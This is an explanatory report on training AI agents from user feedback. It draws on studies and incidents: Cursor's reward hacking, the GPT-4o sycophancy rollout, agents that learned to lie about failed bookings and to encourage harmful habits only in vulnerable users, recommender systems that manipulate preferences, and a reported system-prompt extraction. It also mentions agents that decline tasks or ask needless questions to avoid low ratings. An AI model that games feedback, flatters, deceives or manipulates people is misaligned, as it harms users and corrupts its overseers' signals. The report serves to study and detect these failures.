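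### The case for real users

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, but argue that exploits are harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". Each attempted exploit therefore alerts developers to a problem, as a bug report would.

Cursor's experience with simulated tasks supports this. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes detect a fake environment and try tricks there that they would not use in production. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on large numbers of synthetic tasks.

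Users also notice faults that model judges miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) had models revise answers that users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. For the smaller model, the rates were 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong judge model that did not see the complaint preferred that revision in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's.

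Those two figures are rough, because people often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem. The check was much more reliable for errors the researchers had planted, and on those errors the judge preferred the correct revision 54.6% and 80.9% of the time. A filter like the one in RLHI may therefore discard useful complaints.

Still, Cursor's examples only partly fit its argument. Neither exploit had to fool a user. A broken tool call presumably annoyed people, but Cursor's software discarded the example along with their reaction. Staff discovered the excess of questions because they were tracking the rate of edits. Jackson and colleagues also say their argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and feedback gaming puts that in doubt.

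### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the existing rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the main reward scores honest answers 0.5 higher than flattering ones. If the thumbs reward reduces this lead by 0.3 and two other changes reduce it by 0.15 each, honest answers stay ahead after any one change, but flattering answers lead by 0.1 after all three. Strong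 selection can turn even a small lead like this into a large shift in behaviour.

The new model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test relied partly on the same kind of reaction that the new reward had trained the model to earn. No test required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI decided the positive numbers outweighed the testers' unease.

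The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything, and VentureBeat (2025) describes reports of it supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

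It is uncertain how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not compare the model with one trained without that reward. The model's instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them, and that they included a direction for the model to match "the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking".

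OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when A/B results were good, and that it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised users more choice of personality. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that by November 2025 the options in GPT-5.1 included "Friendly", "Professional" and "Candid". Choosing "Candid" in advance is better evidence that a user wants criticism than a thumbs rating given just after a compliment.

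### Consequences and impressions

The GPT-4o update shows that real users can approve of a worse model. It also partly supports Cursor's argument, because users exposed the fault within days. But they did so mainly through public complaints, and the only user feedback in the training reward was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The two companies' signals differ in what users know when they give them. A programmer may have already seen the code fail before keeping or removing an edit, while a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs up or down has usually only read the answer.

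| Reaction | What the user knows by then | How an agent could earn it without better work |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an edit | Whether the code has worked so far | Make only safe edits |
| Not complaining in the next message | Whether anything looks wrong yet | Hide the fault |
| Thumbs up | How the answer reads | Agree with the user |
| Heart | How the conversation felt | End it warmly |

In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues based an assistant's reward on users' impressions, using the hearts they gave to its messages. Hearts were a reasonable choice, partly because new users who gave them to a share of messages ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. A reward model trained to predict hearts also did well on ten earlier versions of the assistant, where its average scores correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave each version hearts.

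They then trained one assistant with a small weight on predicted hearts and another with three times that weight. In an A/B test, the two received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than an assistant trained without this reward, but their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the more heavily trained assistant sometimes said goodbye in consecutive turns. Users often give a heart when a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have received one. Predicted hearts were useful for comparing models that had not been trained on them, but training on them led models to say goodbye more often.

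Consequences are better evidence than impressions, but they can mislead too. An edit may stay in the codebase for years because nobody notices its security flaw. Consequences can also be slow to appear, and Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual responses. In the four days between the launch of the GPT-4o update and the start of the rollback, a loop as fast as Cursor's could have produced 19 new versions. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished results. Users will also see less of how the agent worked.

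For the memo agent, a late signal could be whether a councillor still relies on a memo after opponents have attacked its figures in committee. Few memos get that much scrutiny, so the institute could not train on this signal alone, but it could use it to check whether the thumbs ratings are reliable. If memos with a thumbs-up hold up no better in committee than other memos, the institute should stop training on those ratings.

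### Learning which users to manipulate

An agent can also learn to treat users differently according to how they give feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model, usually Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. Over several rounds, the agent, also based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. The training method, KTO, needs only individual answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

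The experiment covered four kinds of conversation:

- In the therapy setting, users described a harmful habit and wanted encouragement. The agent learned to encourage gambling, drug use and even violence.
- In the booking setting, the agent's booking tool failed, but users could not see the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking. The agent learned to leave out the dangers, because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.
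- In the political setting, the agent learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had gone through safety training. In the booking setting, users gave their ratings before they could find out that they had no ticket.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy users so that most preferred sound advice and only a minority would still reward encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the agent learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

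Even a small minority of vulnerable users can create an incentive to encourage bad habits selectively. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and that encouraging a bad habit instead of giving sound advice raises the reward by 1 with them and lowers it by 1 with anyone else. Encouraging everyone would change the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.02. With a smaller minority, this gain would shrink but remain positive.

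The agent had access to a short profile of each user, and the profiles of vulnerable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It also learned to tell the two kinds of user apart when their profiles differed only in favourite colour. In another test, with equal numbers of both kinds and identical opening messages, it had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

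Paid raters usually reveal much less about themselves to the model than a councillor who uses the memo agent every week, so the model can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. If one councillor rewards memos that support her party and another rewards memos that challenge his, the agent could satisfy both by changing its conclusion to suit each reader.

The experiment does not measure how often this happens with real users. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices were designed to lead to good experiences, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They argue only that some real users probably give feedback like this. Han and colleagues' results make that more plausible, because training on hearts had its largest effects in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour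 in the same settings.

### How safety training and filtering fared

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the agent's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the problem to begin with. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained agent scored the same as the original model because the test questions contained none of the clues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

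They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter. These often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the agent from lying about bookings. The agent instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather, and the filter often missed this. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised clearly harmful answers well, but the agent still learned to give them, even though only borderline examples were left in the training data.

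Reading the agent's reasoning would not have solved the problem either. When one of the therapy agents wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These results do not rule out better filters, and judges much stronger than GPT-4o-mini are now available. But any filter still needs more than the conversation as input. For the memo agent, it also needs the sources and the search log.

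### Who responds and who stays silent

Feedback from a few users can mislead developers even if it is all sincere. In Han and colleagues' data, about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the 28% increase was a rise from about 1 to 1.28 hearts per thousand messages. They trained their reward model with every message without a heart as a negative example, although most users who didn't give a heart had probably never considered it.

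People who do respond differ from those who don't. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system for which 34% of the feedback was positive, although its estimated true quality was 83%. If q is the share of satisfied users, and satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at rates a and b, then the positive share of the feedback is

q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b).

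With q = 0.83, this equals 0.34 when dissatisfied users respond about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones.

The institute cannot determine q from the clicks alone. Suppose 1,000 memos receive 10 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. If 500 readers were satisfied and 2% of them responded, while 4% of the other 500 did, that would produce these counts. So would 800 satisfied readers responding at 1.25% and the other 200 at 10%.

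Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic and weight each topic by how often it comes up, rather than by how much feedback it attracts. This corrects for topics that attract unusually large amounts of feedback, but not for dissatisfied users giving feedback more often within every topic. Their best method therefore adds rough assumptions about how often each kind of user gives feedback. In tests with simulated users, its estimates of quality were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 22 to 33 for similar methods without those assumptions and 25 to 43 for the raw average.

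The method thus depends on knowing something about the people who don't respond. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest basing assumptions about these people on the number of thumbs up and how far thumbs down outnumber them, but both figures depend on quality as well as on who responds. The institute can learn about them more directly by asking a random sample of councillors about their last memo and following up with those who don't answer.

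Unequal response rates also affect what the agent learns. If 5% of councillors respond 19 times as often as the others, they provide half of all the feedback. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict reactions well by recognising the type of conversation, without learning what made a response good. For this and other reasons, they used predicted user reactions only as extra scores for choosing training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

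Even sincere complaints may not apply to other people. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, only 47.9% of complaints were about something that should change for everyone who asked the same question. If a councillor asks for a memo on school meals and then says she wanted only vegetarian options, the agent should remember that preference for her and not apply it to other councillors.

### Warning signs

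The institute can watch for several signs that the memo agent is gaming its feedback:

- The agent more often does things that avoid a bad rating, such as asking questions, issuing broken tool calls, declining tasks or ending conversations. The institute should track how often each of these happens and count discarded examples too, since Composer's first exploit was hidden among them.
- Two reward models disagree about a new version. At Meta, a reward model trained on users' conversations preferred one new version's responses to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement then fell by 2.9% among active users. Nie and colleagues now treat a large disagreement, or a preference above 65%, as a sign of over-optimisation.
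- Thumbs improve while later results do not, for example when councillors like the memos more but use them less in committee. To detect slow changes, the institute can keep a small random group of councillors on an older version for several months.
- Most of the improvement comes from one topic or a few users. In that case, editors should read the conversations with the highest rewards. A random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two from a group that makes up 2% of users, and there is a 13% chance that it would include none.
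- The agent's conclusions change with the reader. Editors can test this by asking the same question under different user profiles and comparing the memos. The tone and the choice of examples may reasonably differ, but the estimated effect on shop takings should not.
- Experienced editors feel that something is off but cannot say what. The institute should decide before the test begins who can delay a release for this reason, because good ratings will make the editors' doubts easy to dismiss.

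## When the agent changes the people who judge it

The warning signs in the previous section assume that editors and councillors apply the same standard from one month to the next. But reading the agent's memos may change what they believe about congestion charging, how they like a memo to sound, or how readily they let the agent decide for them. An induced preference change is a change in what people want or approve of that is caused by the agent they are judging. It has a more lasting effect than an overlooked error, which leaves an editor's standard unchanged, because she will judge the next hundred memos by her new standard and the agent will train on all of those judgments. If approval then rises from 60% to 80%, we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the memos came closer to the editors' original standard or the editors' standard shifted to favour the memos.

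### Ratings given after a change of mind

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattering answers change how people judge their own behaviour. They first measured how common such answers are in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so current rates may differ.

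Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US then measured the effect of such answers. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read an AI reply that endorsed or criticised what that person had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an endorsing or critical AI model over eight turns of live chat. The table compares ratings on a seven-point scale from people who got endorsing replies with ratings from people who got critical ones.

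| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were more willing to ask it again. The effect on their judgment was the same when the tone was warmer and whether the reply was labelled as AI or human, although participants trusted replies labelled as AI less. One likely reason for the effect is that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

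The experiments had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences could therefore come partly from critical replies making people less sure of themselves. The researchers also measured intentions right after a single exchange, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

The order of events matters most for an improvement loop, because people rated each reply after it had influenced them and so judged it partly by beliefs it had strengthened. Suppose a councillor half believes a congestion charge will empty the shops. She reads a memo that agrees, becomes more certain, and then rates the memo as accurate. Her rating is sincere, but she might have rated the same claim lower before reading the memo.

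### Approval and regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. A Claude model classified the conversations, so no researcher had to read them. It looked for three kinds of risk, which the study calls disempowerment potential:

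- The assistant might distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming that neighbours are spying on her.
- It might replace her value judgments, for example by declaring her partner toxic and telling her to leave.
- It might take over actions that should express her values, for example by writing every message she sends to someone she is dating.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or higher risk of at least one kind.

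The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. But conversations with signs that the assistant had in fact displaced a user's value judgments or actions were much less likely than average to get one. For example, some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". When users had adopted false beliefs, however, their ratings stayed above average, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

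The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier used expressions of regret as one of its signs, and people who have just expressed regret will naturally give fewer thumbs-up. The sample also includes only people who chose to rate a conversation, and it cannot show how the same person would have rated a different answer. But the exception for false beliefs matters to anyone who plans to rely on later complaints, because people can regret a bad influence only once they have recognised it.

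Developers do not usually train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model (their term for a reward model), trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used the preference model for best-of-N selection, with N up to 32. Increasing N did not change the share of disempowering answers much. By the covariance formula from the section on selection, this means that such answers scored about as well as the others on average. The preference model was therefore better than raw approval, which would have favoured disempowering answers, but it would not remove the behaviour from an agent that already had it. The prompts were artificial and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

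### When taste follows the output

These studies measured one exchange or one conversation at a time. In an improvement loop, people's choices shape the next version of the agent, and that version's outputs shape their next choices. The theory of curated retraining had assumed that preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends it to preferences that change along with the model.

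They describe each output x by a list of features, such as how formal or how confident it is. A second list, w, holds people's current liking for each feature. The reward of x is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the matching entry in w. Every round has two updates:

1. Curated retraining produces the next model, with kept outputs making up a fraction η of the training data and reference data the rest. The new probability of x is (1 − η) × its share of the reference data + η × its old probability × H(x), where H(x) is the factor by which people's choices make x more common.
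2. People's taste moves towards what the new model produces. The new w is (1 − α) × the old w + α × the average features of the new model's outputs, where α is the speed at which taste adapts.

Without reference data (η = 1), the system has one possible end state for each output, in which the model produces only that output and people's taste matches it exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that if an output starts with a large enough lead in both the model's probabilities and people's taste, the system will end in that output's state, unless another output has identical features. They call this winner lock-in.

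With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end state whatever the model and its users favoured at first. That end state depends on the reference data, η and how people choose and adapt.

### Two memo styles over twenty rounds

Suppose the memo agent writes in a confident style and a cautious one, and that the memos are equally good. Let p be the share of confident memos. Let d be the preference gap, which runs from −1 if editors fully favour the cautious style to 1 if they fully favour the confident one. Each time, an editor sees two random memos and keeps one. With probability p², both are confident. With probability 2p(1 − p), there is one of each, and she keeps the confident one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−τd)), where τ measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. Adding the two cases and simplifying gives the new share,

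p' = p + p(1 − p) × tanh(τd/2),

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0. The preference gap then drifts towards the current mix:

d' = (1 − α) × d + α × (2p' − 1).

This example uses τ = 2, so that an editor with the strongest possible preference picks her favourite style 88% of the time, and α = 0.2. At the start, 60% of memos are confident and the editors have no preference. In the first round, the confident share therefore stays at 60%, but reading mostly confident memos moves the editors' gap from 0 to 0.04. In the second round, the share rises to 0.6 + 0.24 × tanh(0.04) = 0.61, and the gap widens to 0.08. The table shows later rounds and two cases in which some of the training memos are reference memos, half of them confident and half cautious.

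| Round | Confident share, no reference memos | Chance that an editor picks confident over cautious, no reference memos | Confident share, one-fifth reference memos | Confident share, half reference memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 69% | 60% | 57% | 51% |
| 10 | 93% | 74% | 60% | 51% |
| 20 | over 99% | 87% | 71% | 50% |
| Eventually | 100% | 88% | 83% | 50% |

If the editors' taste had not changed, the share of confident memos would have stayed at 60%. If the agent had started with 40% confident memos, the cautious style would have taken over at the same speed. Two institutes with editors who started out identical could therefore end up with opposite house styles, and the editors at each would sincerely prefer their own.

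A style that starts out more common can also reverse editors' initial preference for another. Suppose editors at first pick cautious memos 55% of the time, but 70% of the agent's memos are confident. The cautious style would slowly win if the editors' taste stayed fixed. If their taste drifts instead, they slightly favour confident memos by the second round, and 97% of memos are confident by the tenth.

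If one-fifth of the memos are reference memos, this process slows and stops short of a complete takeover, but the result still depends on the starting point. An agent that began with 40% confident memos would end up at 17% instead of 83%. If half of the memos are reference memos, both agents return to an even split.

In this example, the imbalance shrinks only if reference memos make up more than one-third of the training data. Near an even split, once the editors' taste has adjusted to the current mix, a round of choices multiplies any imbalance by about 1 + τ/4, which is 1.5 here. Mixing in reference memos multiplies it by η, the share of kept memos in the training data. The imbalance shrinks if the product is below 1, so η must be less than two-thirds. When editors choose more sharply, τ is higher and more reference memos are needed. With τ = 5, they must make up more than five-ninths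 of the data.

The model also guarantees each style a minimum share of the output, regardless of anyone's taste. This minimum is the style's share of the reference memos multiplied by the reference memos' share of the training data. If a third of the training memos are reference memos, the institute can keep at least 8% of memos cautious by making 24% of the reference memos cautious. Wei and colleagues use this result to choose reference data that costs less. In a test with ten classes of pictures, they wanted each of four expensive classes to keep at least an 8% share. Reference data chosen for this purpose met the target at a cost of about 44,000 units, while evenly mixed reference data missed it at 41,000 and met it at 65,600.

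### Which assumptions carry the result

The most important assumption is that people come to like whatever they see more of. Wei and colleagues support it with studies, including evidence that writing with an opinionated AI assistant shifted people's opinions. These studies show that exposure can change views, but they do not establish the specific rule that quality plays no role and people gradually forget their original taste. Editors may instead tire of a style that appears in every memo, and their taste would then push the agent back towards variety. Some editors may also keep to a standard for a reason, such as having seen confident forecasts fail.

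If editors also read memos from elsewhere, split evenly between the styles, their taste would drift more slowly and less far. But without reference data, even a tiny lasting preference for confident memos would still lead to that style taking over completely, because small advantages add up when the agent is retrained on chosen memos, as they do when preferences are fixed.

Reference data works in the model because it never changes. An institute that asks its editors to write new reference memos each year will gradually get memos in the agent's style, especially if the editors draft with the agent's help. The institute should collect many reference memos before it starts using the agent, or get them from writers who do not read the agent's work.

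The proof of a single end state also requires a much stricter condition than the examples suggest is necessary. For τ = 2, kept outputs must make up fewer than about one in 30,000 training examples, whereas the two-style calculation requires fewer than two in three. The proof has to cover every possible set of outputs and features, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that its constants describe the worst case.

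The main experiment leaves the effect of drifting taste largely untested. A generator made pictures in ten classes for 20 rounds, with a formula standing in for the users. When the formula favoured aeroplanes at the start, their share rose from about 10% to over 95%, and when it favoured cats, cats took over instead. With 90% reference data, all classes stayed near 10% in both cases. But the simulated taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so at least 82% of the original preference remained at the end. A fixed preference would have produced nearly the same takeover, so the case for drifting taste still depends on the equations.

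### When changing people pays

In that model, the editors' taste drifts as an unplanned side effect of what they read. But an agent that optimizes its reward over many interactions can learn to change people because doing so increases its later reward. Researchers have studied this mostly in recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos that a user sees next.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender system that showed each user 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources and earned a reward for each click. Based on studies of social media, they made simulated users more attached to their own side after seeing opposing political content. The system learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it first tested what she clicked on, then showed her mostly right-wing articles, although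 she rarely clicked on them. In the second half of the 30 recommendations, it showed her left-wing articles, which she now clicked on more often than she would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but did not use this strategy with centrists, whose preferences it could not change.

A simple recommender that tried sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful one earned about as much. So manipulation was not necessary for a high reward, yet repeated training runs produced it. The simulation does not show that real recommenders behave this way, because its designers built in the effect that the system exploited.

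The reward function counted clicks the same way throughout, so a developer who checked the scoring code would have found nothing wrong. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this influence on users "user tampering", to distinguish it from an agent altering its own reward function. A system exploits user tampering if it learns to behave differently than it would have if its recommendations could not affect users' later preferences.

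In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured the harm from such changes, also with simulated users. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the preferences users had at the time, by the preferences they started with, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The random recommendations stand in for what would have happened without the system.

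| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimizes all three scores over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender was clearly the best on observed engagement, the measure available to a company, but its recommendations had no value when judged by the preferences its users had started with. The third recommender got about 30% less observed engagement than the second and did far better on the other two measures. It also worked when the researchers trained it on a model of users learned from past choices, which is all a real company would have. However, as in the political simulation, the designers had made some preferences easier to satisfy than others, so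 a system could score higher by changing what people preferred.

Optimizing only for the next step reduces an agent's incentive to manipulate people but does not remove it. Even the short-sighted recommender pushed users' preferences in the same direction as the long-term one, though less strongly. Some influence, such as clickbait, is rewarded immediately, and only a system that optimizes further ahead will account for the loss of trust that follows. A memo agent that trains on one rating at a time is short-sighted in this sense, so it has little incentive to cultivate a councillor over months, but it can still learn to win her over within a single memo.

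### Whose preferences should count

An agent that changes what a person wants may satisfy her new preferences perfectly and still have done something she would have rejected before the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers to which preferences an agent should serve, and finds that each either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids nearly all influence.

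In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI system shows them to him anyway, he starts to believe them and wants more. His first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, according to his preferences at the time.

If the system serves whatever Bob wants at each moment, converting him gives a total reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, which is more than leaving him alone gives. If only his final preferences count, conversion is rewarded from the first step, because the converted Bob approves of everything that happened. Ordinary RLHF resembles this last case, since people judge an answer after reading it. People often understand their own interests better in hindsight, which is a reason to trust their later preferences, but only if the agent being evaluated did not produce that hindsight.

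Serving Bob's earlier preferences would protect him here. But if he already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him a believer and try to pull him back if he began to doubt them. Serving earlier preferences can even make a person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he will hate the life once he has it. A system that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

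A third possibility is to serve the preferences a person would hold on reflection, with better information and fewer biases. This is attractive in principle, but nobody can observe those preferences directly, so someone has to decide what they are. A developer confident that councillors would favour congestion charges on reflection could use that belief to justify almost any memo. An agent that pursues a person's ideal preferences may also move her actual preferences further from that ideal, as the poet's case illustrates.

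Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule: an agent may influence a person only if every version of her that could result would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no agent. Among the policies that pass, the agent should choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Unlike a ban on changing anyone, this rule permits some influence. But a single dissenting version can block a policy, and in Bob's case the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

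Their analysis assumes that the system knows all possible preferences and how they change. So even if developers could read a person's preferences perfectly, her earlier and later selves would still disagree.

### Telling learning from manipulation

The numbers in Bob's case would also fit a change that most people would call education. Suppose an editor dislikes memos with statistical appendices. The agent includes one anyway, she learns to read it, and from then on she wants one in every memo. Her ratings run from −100 to +100, just as Bob's do. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the mathematical structure alone may not determine which influence is acceptable, so someone has to look at how the change came about.

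The test for user tampering is whether the system would behave differently if it couldn't change anyone. It detects the recommender that polarized its users, but it would also flag a good teacher, who would have little reason to explain anything to students who couldn't learn. Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment separates these cases better. They consider a person disempowered when her beliefs become less accurate, when her value judgments stop reflecting her own values, or when her actions don't fit those values. Changing her behaviour or getting her to defer does not by itself disempower her. A patient who follows a competent doctor's advice, for example, defers without losing anything she cares about.

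Whether someone resisted is not a reliable guide either. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the users themselves mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts. Anthropic describes these users as "voluntarily ceding" their judgment, and says Claude went along instead of redirecting them. A councillor who asks the agent how to vote has agreed to be influenced, but she may still expect it to mention the evidence on the other side.

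There is also a strong case that an agent ought to change people. A memo on congestion charging is hardly worth writing if it never changes a councillor's view. People seek tutoring and therapy because they want to think or act differently. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to the critical model were more willing to repair a relationship than those who talked to the flattering one, and many would probably be glad of that later. An agent that protected everyone's initial opinions would fail all these people. It would also preserve the effects of earlier persuasion by people or other software.

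For factual beliefs, the institute can check whether the change follows the evidence. It could record a councillor's estimate of the effect on shop takings before and after she reads a memo, then have an editor show her the strongest evidence that the memo left out. If she then abandons her new estimate, the memo had persuaded her by omission, but if she keeps it, she has probably learned something. This takes too long to do for every memo, but the institute would learn more about the agent's influence from a few dozen such interviews than from thousands of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

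There is no correct answer for taste, so to detect a change in it the institute needs people whose taste the agent has not affected. It could ask outside editors, who don't otherwise read the agent's memos, to judge the same pairs as its own staff. Small shifts take many comparisons to detect. In the two-style example, staff pick the confident memo 60% of the time by the fifth round, while outsiders would still pick it 50% of the time. Each group needs about 200 comparisons before that gap is twice its standard error. By the tenth round, about 30 comparisons each would be enough, but by then 93% of the agent's memos are confident. Counting styles in the agent's output takes less work and gives an earlier warning, provided someone has thought of the right style to count.

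If the two groups disagree, the staff may still be right, because they may have learned from experience that confident memos serve councillors better. The institute can ask the staff for their reasons and evidence and show these to the outsiders. If the outsiders then agree, the staff probably learned something that they can explain and others can check. If the outsiders still disagree, the staff may have just grown used to the agent, and the institute should give the staff's recent ratings less weight in training.

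## Deciding whether a new version is better

Suppose outside editors compare memos by the current agent and its proposed successor on 20 questions and prefer the successor's memo 11 times. If the two versions were equally good, editors would still prefer the successor's memo 11 or more times in 41% of such trials. The institute needs many more comparisons, and it also needs tests that can detect faults that misleading feedback may have trained into the new version.

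### How many comparisons one decision takes

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard estimate of how many comparisons a team needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × δ²).

Here δ is the distance between the new version's true win rate and 50%. The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of declaring two equal versions different. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called its power.

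| True win rate | Comparisons | Editor hours, at 40 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 785 | 523 |
| 60% | 196 | 131 |
| 65% | 87 | 58 |
| 70% | 49 | 33 |

Reaching 90% power takes about a third more comparisons. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges in medicine, gives about 114 as the number needed to detect a 65% win rate at that power.

The measured win rate includes the editors' mistakes. If the new version writes the better memo on 60% of questions and editors are right 84% of the time, they will choose its memo only 57% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split takes about 420 comparisons.

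Many evaluations are much smaller. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation, and a test with 100 comparisons has 80% power only if the true win rate is at least 64%. Of the 34 pairs of chatbots that Lee examined, each with at least 200 human comparisons, six had win rates between 40% and 60%. A small test of such a pair will often find no significant difference even if one chatbot is better.

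Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error is 14 percentage points either way, so a pilot can detect only very large differences. The institute would do better to decide in advance how large an improvement would justify a new version.

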